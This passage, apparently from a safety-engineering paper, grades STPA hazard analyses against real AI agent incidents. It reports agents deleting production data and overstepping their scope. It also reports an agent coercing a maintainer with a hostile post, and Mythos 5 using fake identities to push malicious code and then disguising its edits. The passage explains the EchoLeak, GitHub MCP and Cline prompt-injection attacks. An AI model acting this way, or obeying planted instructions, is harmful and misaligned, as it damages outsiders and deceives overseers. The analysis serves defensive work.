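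H-8 is the hazard of dependencies that prevent a safe rollback. Backups stored inside the volume they are supposed to protect are such a dependency if "rollback" includes restoring a customer's data. But the recovery constraint for H-8 concerns a company that cannot roll back or shut down the AI system, and the lost backups do not count on that narrower reading. PocketOS would be a hazard-only match on the broader reading. Under the rule for ambiguous entries, it is an omission inside the structure, and the analysis lacks a cause for the mistaken target.

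That grade does not reflect a larger gap, which is that none of the analyses, including the coding-agent one, includes Railway as a controller. Railway decided what the token allowed, how quickly a deletion took effect and where the backups were kept.

### The other analyses

| Analysis | AWS, December 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Schulker | Outside the structure (forward) | Outside the structure (forward) |
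| *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* | Outside the structure (forward) | Outside the structure (forward) |
| Mylius | Omission inside the structure (forward) | Outside the structure (forward) |
| Barrett and colleagues | Outside the structure (retrospective) | Outside the structure (forward) |
| Doshi and colleagues | Outside the structure (retrospective) | Outside the structure (forward) |
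| Walsh and colleagues | Outside the structure (retrospective) | Outside the structure (forward) |
| Carlucci and colleagues | Omission inside the structure (retrospective) | Omission inside the structure (retrospective) |
| Tetteh and colleagues | Outside the structure (retrospective) | Outside the structure (retrospective) |

Mylius does best among the forward tests. One of the unsafe control actions printed in the paper is an agent keeping access to data for longer than its task requires, and Amazon identifies excess access as the fault in the AWS outage. But Mylius's entries concern data leaks, not an agent taking down a service. In the PocketOS deletion, nobody had given the agent the access in the first place.

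In Barrett and colleagues' analysis, human controllers can take an agent out of operation, but they couldn't do so in time to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. Doshi and colleagues' proposed enforcement program relies on tool labels, which suit a calendar agent's narrow tools. A shell's label would probably indicate only that the tool runs commands, so the program would have to read the command itself to detect a deletion.

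### Adding the hosting provider

An analyst can fix the coding-agent analysis by drawing the provider as a fourth controller. The provider receives requests from the engineer and the agent, and controls the stored data and backups. Its feedback includes which services are using a volume and where the backups are.

The repair also needs a new loss, because the rental firms had no place in the original list. Continuing Carlucci and colleagues' numbering, L-7 is that the company's customers cannot run their businesses. Two hazards follow. In H-9, the company cannot restore data that a live service needs, which leads to L-7 and to lost revenue (L-4). In H-10, data still exists after the company should have erased it, which leads to legal trouble (L-5). The provider's command "delete volume" becomes CA-8, and the four questions give these entries:

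| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-8.1: The provider does not delete a volume when the customer has confirmed the request and the law requires erasure | H-10 |
| Given | UCA-8.2: The provider deletes a volume when a live service depends on it and no authorised person has confirmed the request | H-9 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | UCA-8.3: The provider deletes a volume before the customer has had time to notice a mistaken request and cancel it | H-9 |
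| Stopped too soon or applied too long | UCA-8.4: The provider continues the deletion into the backups when the customer still needs them to restore a live service | H-9 |

UCA-8.2 describes the PocketOS deletion. UCA-8.3 and UCA-8.4 explain why a mistaken request became an emergency. The last row is relevant because Abdelwahab describes what happened as a cascading delete, and a cascade can run on too long. The row is easy to skip because deleting a volume looks like a single act with no duration.

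The next step is to ask why the provider would give the command in UCA-8.2. In one scenario, the provider makes the wrong decision despite correct feedback. Railway's API carried out any request with a valid token and sufficient access, regardless of whether a live service was using the volume. In another scenario, the provider receives bad feedback. The token indicated that the account's owner had authorised any action, when the owner had wanted only to manage domains. Narrower tokens would address only the second scenario, because an agent with a legitimate production token could still delete the wrong volume.

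Inverting UCA-8.2 gives the safety constraint that the provider must not delete a volume that a live service depends on until an authorised person has confirmed the request by a route the agent cannot use. Crane asks for a very similar safeguard, a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, would not meet that standard because an agent can do it. Confirmation by text message or email would meet it if the agent cannot read the message.

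Railway's changes meet a different constraint, the one from UCA-8.3, and the delay for backups deals with much of UCA-8.4. As Abdelwahab describes the new API, it still accepts a deletion that no person has confirmed, but someone then has 48 hours to notice. That would have been enough for PocketOS, because Crane knew within minutes. But a volume deleted on a Friday afternoon would be gone by Sunday afternoon, and a firm that opens its monthly accounts on Monday might find out too late.

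If the diagram included the provider, the analyst would also have to examine the provider's other commands. One entry for "Issue token" would be that the provider issues a token for the whole account when the customer needs one only for domains. One for "Restore data" would be that the provider restores the data too late, after the customer's own customers have arrived to collect their cars. This also happened, and requiring providers to publish recovery times, as Crane demands, would be a suitable constraint.

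The repaired analysis would fully match the PocketOS deletion, but only because the analyst started from that deletion. A fairer test is whether the new entries help with later failures.

### Destructive failures since June 2026

The comparison excludes one widely reported case because there is no agreement that an agent gave the command. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished cut of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the programme director of the broadcaster, TV4, who blamed the "human factor" and a backup that did not work. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) also reports TV4's denial.

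Two other cases are detailed enough to grade, although each is known only from one developer's Reddit post. Both happened after Carlucci and colleagues published their analysis, so they test whether it anticipated later failures.

**A live database used as scratch space.** *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July case in which a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix problems in the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structures, to compare two versions of the structure. For this Prisma needs a "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds, and the agent gave it the live database's address. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and rebuilt the structure from outdated files, so two tables disappeared altogether. The developer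 recovered much of the content from backups and other sources.

UCA-7.1 does not clearly apply, because comparing database structures was part of the job. UCA-3.1 applies, because the agent had unrestricted access to production. But the developer had set up that access deliberately, and none of the five causes linked to UCA-3.1 clearly explains why, so the case is an omission inside the structure.

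The repaired analysis would not have caught it either. The database was at a hosting provider, Supabase, but Prisma emptied the tables through an ordinary database connection, without asking the provider to delete a volume. To catch it, the analyst would need to add the database tool as another controller, with the command "reset database". Prisma's makers have since addressed this in version 8, which has neither a reset command nor a shadow database, according to Madden (2026) in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*.

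In September a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to copy some files and repair the copies without changing the originals. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that ten of eleven repair tasks went well. In the last one, the agent had to rebuild a test area containing 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another location. While clearing the area, the agent followed the junctions to the developer's working files and deleted 48,218 of those files in under two minutes. It also destroyed the stored file contents that git needed to restore them. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* notes that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup.

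This agent apparently understood its task correctly, so archetype 9 does not fit. It also had no information from another context, which rules out archetype 13. On a generous reading, UCA-7.1 still covers the deletion, because the agent went beyond the files it was supposed to touch. The grade is again an omission inside the structure.

The missing cause is archetype 22, a correct command that reaches the wrong target. The table links it only to people shutting down the wrong copy of the model. It fits the junctions almost exactly and comes close to fitting the July case and PocketOS, where the agents were also wrong about what they were acting on. One more entry in that row would have linked it to the agent's shell commands too. That entry would have given engineers a specific requirement, that the agent confirm where a path, address or volume leads before it deletes anything.

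## EchoLeak and the GitHub leak

In EchoLeak and the GitHub leak, a stranger put the dangerous instruction in text that the agent would read while working for its user. Security researchers call this **prompt injection**. There was no attacker in the cases where agents deleted databases and email. Both leaks were demonstrations, and there is no documented harm to a customer from either.

### An email and a bug report

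Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a person's email and other internal data. Researchers at Aim Labs found that a single crafted email could make it disclose some of that data to an outsider. The victim only had to use Copilot, which retrieved the email without the victim clicking on it. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how the attack got past several defences, including a Microsoft classifier meant to detect planted instructions.

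Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and according to Willison (2025), it had been fixed by 11 June. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* quotes Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates the GitHub leak on demo accounts. GitHub stores code in public and private repositories, and anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. The test user had a public Pac-Man game and several private projects. The researchers planted instructions in an issue on the game, and the user asked Claude Opus 4 to look at the open issues. The agent read the instructions, fetched private data and put it in a proposed change to the public game, where anyone could see it. The data included the user's salary and a plan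 to move to South America.

By default, the app running the agent asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The company sells security tools for agents, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious. But it also published the full record of the agent's run, so others can check what happened.

Invariant Labs says the fault was not in GitHub's code and that GitHub could not fix it alone. In August 2025, GitHub added a check for passwords and other credentials in agents' tool calls involving public repositories, and acknowledged that public content can contain instructions that trick agents (GitHub, 2025). The check would probably miss other private information, such as a salary or a plan to emigrate.

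*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 public records, classifies EchoLeak as a demonstrated capability rather than realised harm. The same label fits the GitHub leak. Both show that this kind of attack can work, but not how often attackers try it or succeed.

### An unauthorised release at Cline

A case from February 2026 did affect users. Cline is a coding agent, and programmers install its command-line version from npm, a public registry of software packages. In December 2025 its developer set up another agent, running on Claude, to sort issues filed on GitHub. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says that any GitHub user could file an issue and the sorting agent could run shell commands. A stranger could therefore plant instructions in an issue and, through another weakness in the build system, reach the credentials for publishing new versions.

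The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January. Cline did not act on the report until Khan made the problem public on 9 February. It then removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. Staff checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one.

On 17 February somebody used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline. For about eight hours, anyone who installed or updated the command-line tool also got OpenClaw, an unrelated assistant they had not asked for. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, though one machine can account for several.

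The damage was small. GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) rates the severity as low. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and a researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026) points out that the installation did not start its background service. Cline found no evidence that user data had leaked. But whoever held the token could have published malicious code instead of OpenClaw.

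The intruder probably got the token by prompt injection, though this has not been proved. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes the intruder as "reportedly" using that route, and The Hacker News could not say who was behind the release. The release also fits record AIR-2026-0036 in Kumar and colleagues' registry, which describes somebody using an exposed release token to publish an unauthorised package. The registry classes 285 records as responsible disclosures or research demonstrations, and this is one of only five among them with a real victim.

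### Feedback that carries a command

In an STPA diagram, commands and feedback travel along separate arrows. This suits the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors could send the software a false signal but not a new task. A language model receives its instructions and its feedback as text in one context. Doshi and colleagues explain that software often adds a tool's output to that context, where it can influence all the model's later reasoning. An email that the analyst has drawn as feedback from the inbox can therefore act as a command from a person who is not in the diagram. Microsoft described EchoLeak as "AI command injection" (quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*).

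EchoLeak fits poorly into STPA's class of bad feedback. The lander's sensors reported a touchdown that had not happened, whereas EchoLeak's agent received accurate feedback about the inbox, which did contain that email. The agent was wrong about its task and who had the authority to set it. An analyst who looks only for false or missing signals could check every feedback arrow and still miss this mistake.

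It would help to ask one more question about each feedback arrow: who can write the text that travels along it?

| Case | Commands in the diagram | Feedback that a stranger can write | What the agent could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | The user's questions | Incoming email | Read internal data and include it in an answer |
| GitHub leak | The user's request to look at the issues | Issues on the public repository | Read private repositories and write to a public one |
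| Cline | The staff's instructions for sorting issues | Issues from any GitHub user | Run shell commands |

Feedback from strangers is often harmless. An agent that reads public issues can do little harm if it has no private data and no powerful tools. Willison says the dangerous combination is access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Cline's agent shows that a shell can be dangerous too, because a stranger who controls it can do more than read data.

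The combination is hard to see when an analyst examines permissions one at a time. Copilot's users were entitled to read their own company's data, and an assistant that could not read it would be of little use. The researchers who reported EchoLeak objected that an "underprivileged email" should not have been able to influence what happened to privileged data. Their objection concerns how the two texts interacted inside the model, which a list of file permissions would not show.

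### The coding-agent analysis

All three cases happened before Carlucci and colleagues published their analysis, so the comparisons are retrospective.

The GitHub leak is an **omission inside the structure**. The agent put text into a repository, which the analysis covers under CA-6, writing code. UCA-6.2 mentions "other harmful content", which could be read to include private data. However, the only cause linked to UCA-6.2 is over-confidence, which might explain why a user would click "Always Allow" but not why the agent fetched the private data.

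Two archetypes elsewhere in the table come nearer to the cause:

- **Archetype 13**, Carlucci and colleagues' entry for information from the wrong context, assumes that the information was accurate where it came from. Hostile text need not be accurate anywhere, and its author means it to apply to exactly the situation in which the agent reads it.
- **Archetype 12**, false or fabricated feedback, at least allows for bad intentions. But it requires a false impression of the state of the system, and a planted instruction can work without making any false statement.

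EchoLeak falls outside the control structure. The agent in the analysis can write code and run shell commands, whereas Copilot disclosed data while answering a question. The analysis has no command for giving an answer or sending a message, so the four questions are never applied to either. For the same reason, the analysis of the invented refund shop missed the leak of customers' addresses. H-1, excess permissions, does not cover EchoLeak either, because Copilot needed access to the data for its ordinary work.

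The first part of Cline's case, an agent running commands for a stranger, fits UCA-7.1 (shell commands beyond the task), but the analysis again lacks the right cause. The second part, the failure to revoke the exposed token, is close to two archetypes in the analysis. The token was missing from the view that staff checked (archetype 17), and the deletion reached the wrong target (archetype 22).

The table links archetype 17 to UCA-3.1, in which an engineer does not reduce a model's excess permissions. This is not a full match because the release token belonged to the release process, not the sorting agent. An outsider used the token after Cline had shut that agent down. The grade is an omission inside the structure, and an analyst could repair the entry by extending it from the model's permissions to any credential the model might have exposed.

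### The other analyses

| Analysis | GitHub leak, May 2025 | EchoLeak, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schulker | Outside the structure (forward) | Omission inside the structure (forward) |
| *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* | Outside the structure (forward) | Outside the structure (forward) |
| Mylius | Hazard-only match (retrospective) | Hazard-only match (retrospective) |
| Barrett and colleagues | Outside the structure (retrospective) | Outside the structure (retrospective) |
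| Doshi and colleagues | Hazard-only match (retrospective) | Outside the structure (retrospective) |
| Walsh and colleagues | Outside the structure (retrospective) | Outside the structure (retrospective) |
| Carlucci and colleagues | Omission inside the structure (retrospective) | Outside the structure (retrospective) |
| Tetteh and colleagues | Outside the structure (retrospective) | Outside the structure (retrospective) |

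EchoLeak is the fairest test of Schulker's analysis because Copilot, like the system for military orders, finds documents and answers questions about them. Schulker asked how an answer could be wrong, late or missing. Schulker could have added an answer that passes information to an outsider as another entry for the same command, but the only loss in the example was a bad planning decision.

Mylius's analysis includes the relevant hazard, sensitive data reaching outsiders, but traces it to an agent that may be scheming. Neither Copilot nor the agent in the GitHub test needed an aim of its own to leak data. Barrett and colleagues exclude malicious people from the scope of their analysis.

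Two of the later analyses include a cause similar to the missing one, but they link it to different harms. Tetteh and colleagues' hazards include a tampered system description, and the wargame includes instructions planted in the drones' surroundings. These examples show that analysts can find this kind of cause. However, neither analysis has a command that would publish somebody's private files, so both leaks remain outside the control structure.

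### Trust labels and flow rules

Doshi and colleagues come closest to a remedy, although they already knew of the GitHub leak. Their proposed labels for tools, covering trust, confidentiality and capabilities, are more useful here than their two requirements for the calendar agent, which do not mention hostile text.

Developers could use those labels to write rules for each case. In the GitHub leak, a rule that private data must not flow into a public repository would have blocked the last step, whatever the agent had read beforehand. In the paper's formal model, the hazardous state is private data reaching a tool that is not authorised to have it. This is the same danger, so that pair is a hazard-only match. For Cline, the useful rule would bar the agent from running shell commands after reading untrusted text. Sorting issues probably does not require a shell, so the rule would have caused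 the company little inconvenience.

Flow rules like these have an advantage over detection software because they don't have to recognise an attack. Doshi and colleagues argue that a detector only makes an attack less likely to succeed, and a persistent attacker may need to succeed just once. Both demonstrations support this argument, since EchoLeak evaded Microsoft's classifier and Invariant Labs reports that many off-the-shelf detectors missed the GitHub attack. A flow rule would also stop the calendar agent from disclosing a medical appointment by mistake, with no attacker involved.

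However, a rule protects only the routes it covers. The program Doshi and colleagues have in mind would intercept tool calls, but in EchoLeak the data would have left through Copilot's answer. The program that displays the answer would therefore need a rule too, which is why EchoLeak is graded outside their structure.

Strict rules also get in the way of ordinary work. Invariant Labs suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session. That rule would have stopped the leak, but it would also stop an agent from copying a bug fix between its user's projects.

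### Whether STPA-Sec supplies the missing entry

STPA-Sec, which Young and Leveson presented in 2013, extends the search for causes to deliberate attacks, which clearly include prompt injection. An analyst who had written down that the agent publishes private data in a public repository would ask how somebody could cause this deliberately, and issues opened by strangers would be among the first things to examine.

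The analyst still cannot learn from the method that an issue can act as an instruction. They have to know this about language models already, as the attacking team in the drone wargame did. An analyst who thought of an issue as ordinary data might consider only the risk of a stranger filing a false bug report.

*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* also criticizes STPA-Sec for not considering data confidentiality and for giving little guidance on information security. Both demonstrations were breaches of confidentiality. Analysts can include such losses, as both teams in the wargame did when they listed the loss of sensitive information, so the criticism is fairer as a complaint about guidance. The paper proposes basing the analysis on data flows, which suits agents well. An analyst who traced both a stranger's email and the company's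 internal data into Copilot's context would see that they meet there.

With that knowledge, an analyst could add the missing entry to the coding-agent analysis:

- **Unsafe control action:** the agent sends or publishes data when the recipient has no right to see it.
- **Loss scenario:** the agent has read text that a stranger could write, and follows an instruction in it.
- **Safety constraint:** once such text is in the agent's context, private data must not leave the company until an authorised person has approved the transfer outside the agent's control.

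The scenario also belongs under UCA-7.1, where it would cover Cline's sorting agent. Training the model to ignore planted instructions would not satisfy the constraint. Claude Opus 4 followed such instructions in Invariant Labs' test despite its safety training. Newer models may resist them better, but in STPA the analyst assumes the worst case.

Doshi and colleagues warn that people who have to confirm too many actions stop reading the requests, and the popularity of "Always Allow" suggests they do. An office assistant reads strangers' email all day, so the constraint requires approval only when private data is about to leave. The assistant can summarise a stranger's email for its own user without approval.

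## Two agents that targeted software maintainers

Jason Lemkin, Summer Yue and PocketOS had all chosen to use the agents that deleted their data. In two other cases from 2026, an agent acted against someone who had no part in deploying it. Both targets maintained open-source software, so they decided whether to accept code from strangers. Among incidents in which agents worked with little supervision, Wang and colleagues also found cases of harm to people who had never used the agent.

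### A rejected contribution

In February 2026, an agent proposed a code change to Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. The agent was built on OpenClaw, the assistant that deleted Yue's email the same month. A volunteer maintainer rejected the change, and the agent then published a post accusing him of discrimination. In a summer 2026 account of its research on misbehaving agents, Anthropic calls the post a "personalized hit piece" meant to coerce him into reversing his decision.

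Anthropic describes the agent as autonomous, which suggests that its operator did not order this post. But an operator can influence such behaviour through the standing instructions in an OpenClaw agent's files. A general instruction to stand up for its work could make an agent more likely to answer a rejection with an attack, even with no mention of maintainers.

### A cyber test with open internet access

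The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks by setting them challenges on simulated networks. *Incident Report* describes one such challenge, which AISI ran 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the conditions differed from those of public use.

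In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and ended every run within an hour of the alert. Its investigation found no resulting harm.

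*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers the behaviour severe. AISI also blames its own test design. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. But the agent also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

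### What happened when researchers corrected the model

During the test, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, telling the model that the people were real should have stopped the attack. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), published in October, reports on this question. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments in full.

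The researchers restarted the task at the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code. A simulator produced the results of its commands, so nothing reached the real internet. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the compaction summary the model was working from. Each indicated either that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test or that the internet was real. They ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels, from no added information to all 16 pieces.

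The added information did not lower the attack rate, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run even with all 16 pieces. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, with the same information in the summary, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. An explicit order in the summary not to attack worked much better, but the model still attacked in three of 25 runs. The replays took place in a simulation, and models sometimes suspected this, so the exact rates may not carry over to a real network.

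The replays point to Thomas's first class of scenario, a wrong decision despite correct feedback. An honest mistake about the maintainer would instead be a faulty process model in STPA's terms, and better feedback would correct it.

The two are hard to separate here, however. When the researchers asked models whether the maintainer was real, the answers contained 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was a simulation. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers' projects contain one too. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions let them finish the task, but they don't know enough about Anthropic's training to confirm it. If the goal of finishing the task distorts the model's picture of the situation, adding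 another feedback channel will not correct that picture.

In a wider test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, the highest rate of the eight models. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, although it usually stated that its tool results were fabricated. Four other models did so in between 0.3% and 8% of runs, and two never did. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement is real.

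### Grading the two cases

All eight analyses get the grade **outside the structure** for both cases, because none lists a loss for somebody in the maintainer's position. Under the grading rules, that omission alone determines the grade. Nobody was harmed in the July case, so there the rule applies to the people the agent targeted. Five of the eight comparisons for the February case are forward tests, as are seven of the eight for the July case.

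Among the eight main failures, the July case is the only forward test of the coding-agent analysis. UCA-7.1 (shell commands beyond the task) covers the attack, because AISI had set the agent to work on a simulated network and the maintainer had no connection to that task.

The causes linked to UCA-7.1 fit less well. Archetype 9, a misread scope, matches what the model wrote about "personas", but in the replays the model continued even when the summary made the scope clear. Archetype 10, a bias towards completing the task, is closer to the cause Järviniemi and colleagues suspect. Archetype 33, in which a blocked process finds another route to its goal, describes how both agents responded when a maintainer blocked them. The table does not link Archetype 10 or 33 to UCA-7.1.

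The best match is between UCA-3.1 and AISI's own decision to give the agents open access, with AISI in the place of the company. UCA-3.1 covers an engineer who leaves an agent with more permissions than its task requires. The agents needed to download tools, but they did not need to open accounts or write to strangers. AISI says it had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Archetype 18, a controller relying on an out-of-date picture, is linked to UCA-3.1 and fits this explanation well. The FRAM part of the same paper also describes a gap that opens overnight when a company upgrades its model but keeps controls calibrated for the old one.

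If AISI had been the only party affected, the July case would probably have been a full, forward match. Carlucci and colleagues anticipated how oversight could fall behind a new model, but their analysis did not include the person this would expose.

The comparison is less direct because the settings differed. Carlucci and colleagues modelled supervised coding work, whereas AISI asked its agents to attack a network and had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. An analyst modelling a hacking test might have thought of outsiders sooner, although AISI designed the test and did not foresee that the agents would target outsiders.

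### Whose losses count

Carlucci and colleagues deliberately listed only the developer's losses. They concede that this appears to understate the stakes, but they regard society as a higher-level stakeholder, affected by the output of the company's system. They argue that mixing the two levels would blur the system boundary and make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements that anyone could act on.

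There is a reasonable argument for drawing the boundary of an STPA narrowly. The boundary should enclose what the designers can control, and no AI company controls a volunteer maintainer. An analyst who tried to model everyone a coding agent might affect would never finish.

However, an analysis with a narrow system boundary can still include losses outside it. In Leveson and Thomas's nuclear plant example, a release of radioactive material is a hazard because it can harm people outside the boundary. An agent's equivalent is a post, message or piece of code that reaches somebody outside. The company can control whether the agent sends it, even though it can't control what happens next.

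The division into company and society also leaves a gap between the two. Carlucci and colleagues' examples of losses to society are loss of life and loss of human control over critical infrastructure or the whole planet. An analysis of dangers on that scale would probably overlook a hostile online post about one maintainer.

Under the narrow list, harm to outsiders counts only indirectly, through the company's reputation (L-3) and legal standing (L-5), and only if somebody traces it back to the company. In July it would have counted to some extent, because AISI disclosed the incident publicly and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. But an agent that attacks a maintainer through fake accounts does the maintainer at least as much damage as one acting openly and may do the company less, so judging only by the company's losses would make hiding the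 connection look like an improvement.

### Adding the maintainer as a stakeholder

Doshi and colleagues' method for the calendar agent begins with the people an agent affects, including those who never chose to use it. They did not apply it to software maintainers, but an analyst could do so like this:

| | February: an agent that contributes code | July: an agent in a cyber test |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect stakeholder | The maintainer who reviews the code | Anyone who runs a project or account that the agent can reach |
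| Value | Being free to refuse code without suffering for it | Keeping the project safe to use |
| Loss | The agent attacks the maintainer in public | Malicious code enters the project |
| Requirement | The agent publishes nothing about a named person unless its operator approves | The agent acts only on systems that belong to the test |
| Specification | Any tool call that publishes text waits for the operator's confirmation | The network carries traffic only to the test systems and to a store of approved tools |

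The entries in the February column are easy to think of in advance, since anyone who lists the people involved in a code contribution will include the reviewer. But they rely on the operator, who might approve a hostile post or click through the request without reading it. The entries in the July column need no one's approval once the network rule is in place, but they are harder to think of in advance because the analyst has to consider people with no visible connection to the task.

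The method gets no credit in the grades for what it could have found, because only printed entries count.

### The open internet as environment

Carlucci and colleagues define the environment as everything outside the stakeholders' control, and note that it can still affect the system. An agent with open internet access can also affect the environment, because it can send commands to any site that accepts a post, a file or a new account. An analyst who has drawn the internet as environment, as Mylius did, never asks the four questions about those commands.

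The agents ran in a sandbox, an environment separated from AISI's other systems, and none of them tried to break out. The sandbox protected AISI, but outsiders were exposed because AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open.

Outsiders also did some of the safety work. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Carlucci and colleagues' control structure already lacked a code reviewer. In July, the maintainer who filled that role worked for a different project and had never agreed to be a safeguard for AISI's test.

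The internet can also connect agents that the analyst has treated as separate, and a diagram with a single agent and a single codebase doesn't show this connection. One of AISI's agents posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

The analyst may not know that the connection exists. Anthropic examined four other incidents in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. An analyst who relied on the description of those tests would have left the internet out of the diagram. Cutting an agent off from the internet is a safety control, so the diagram should show it, along with someone responsible for checking that it works.

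An analyst can do this without modelling the whole internet, by adding a network gateway, which controls what the agent can contact, and a command the agent uses to send or publish something outside the organisation. The four questions then produce an entry that fits both cases, in which the agent keeps pressuring somebody who has already refused. The analyst also needs to define a loss for outsiders, because otherwise the entry has no hazard of its own to lead to.

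AISI now requires a justification for internet access in its tests. It is also building finer network controls, and monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. These measures suit a test better than an agent like the one that approached Matplotlib, which has to write to public projects to be useful. Its operator would have to check what the agent writes before it is sent, and would lose much of the time saved by letting it work alone.

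## The analyses set against whole incident records

The eight failures compared so far all attracted detailed reports, and well-known failures may not be typical. Two collections of incidents published in 2026 allow a wider comparison. Neither is a random sample, but the people who compiled them were not testing STPA, so they had no reason to favour incidents that an STPA covers or misses.

### The Agent Incident Registry

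For their September 2026 registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and press reports. They found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. Every record needed a source they could retrieve and a verbatim quotation from it. They set aside another 52 leads that had no such source.

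| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

In 336 of the records, a generative system (AI that produces text, code or images) took the action itself, and 81 of these (24%) involved realised harm. The share depends heavily on who publishes the records. A single security research site supplied 75 of the 336, and without those 75 the share is 31%.

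STPA was designed for accidents without an attacker, so the 92 failures of that kind matter most for it. Fewer than half of them involve a generative system that acted, as in the Replit deletion. Subtracting one set of Kumar and colleagues' figures from another gives 38 such records, 34 of them with realised harm. Another 44 concern physical machines that run on other kinds of AI, and in the remaining ten the AI did not take the action itself.

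Most records also lack the information an STPA needs. The sources for 390 of the 487 records do not report how the controls performed, and the registry has no usable information on which tools the agent could reach in any of the 487. A reader could rarely tell from such a record whether a safeguard was missing, failed or acted too late.

One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person checked all 487 records. The second person could see the existing labels, so the check does not measure how often two people would independently agree. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest that could have affected which incidents they collected and how they labelled them.

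### 695 incidents and 12 failure modes

In their 2026 study, Wang and colleagues searched two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They looked for 98 agent products by name, records tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". They screened 950 candidates and kept 695 incidents. They excluded cases without an actual failure or harm, so a demonstration such as EchoLeak would not qualify.

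Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 records that the search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents in all. None of the 23 needed a new category, which is some evidence that the categories are broad enough.

They counted an incident as low autonomy if a person took part in each of the agent's contributions, and as high autonomy if the agent led and people only delegated, approved or observed. By this measure, 453 incidents were low autonomy and 242 were high autonomy. Their definition of an agent includes chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot, which have little in common with a coding agent that runs shell commands.

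The two lead authors independently coded 139 of the incidents to test their categories. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.95 for the level of autonomy. For the 12 failure modes, it ranged from 0.74 for behavioural drift to 0.93 for unclear role. These good scores show that two people who had developed the definitions together applied them in much the same way.

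### How the registry exposes a gap in a benchmark

Kumar and colleagues used their registry to audit InjecAgent, a benchmark that tests whether an agent follows instructions planted in a tool's output. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases, which pair each of 17 tools a user might call with each of 62 attacks.

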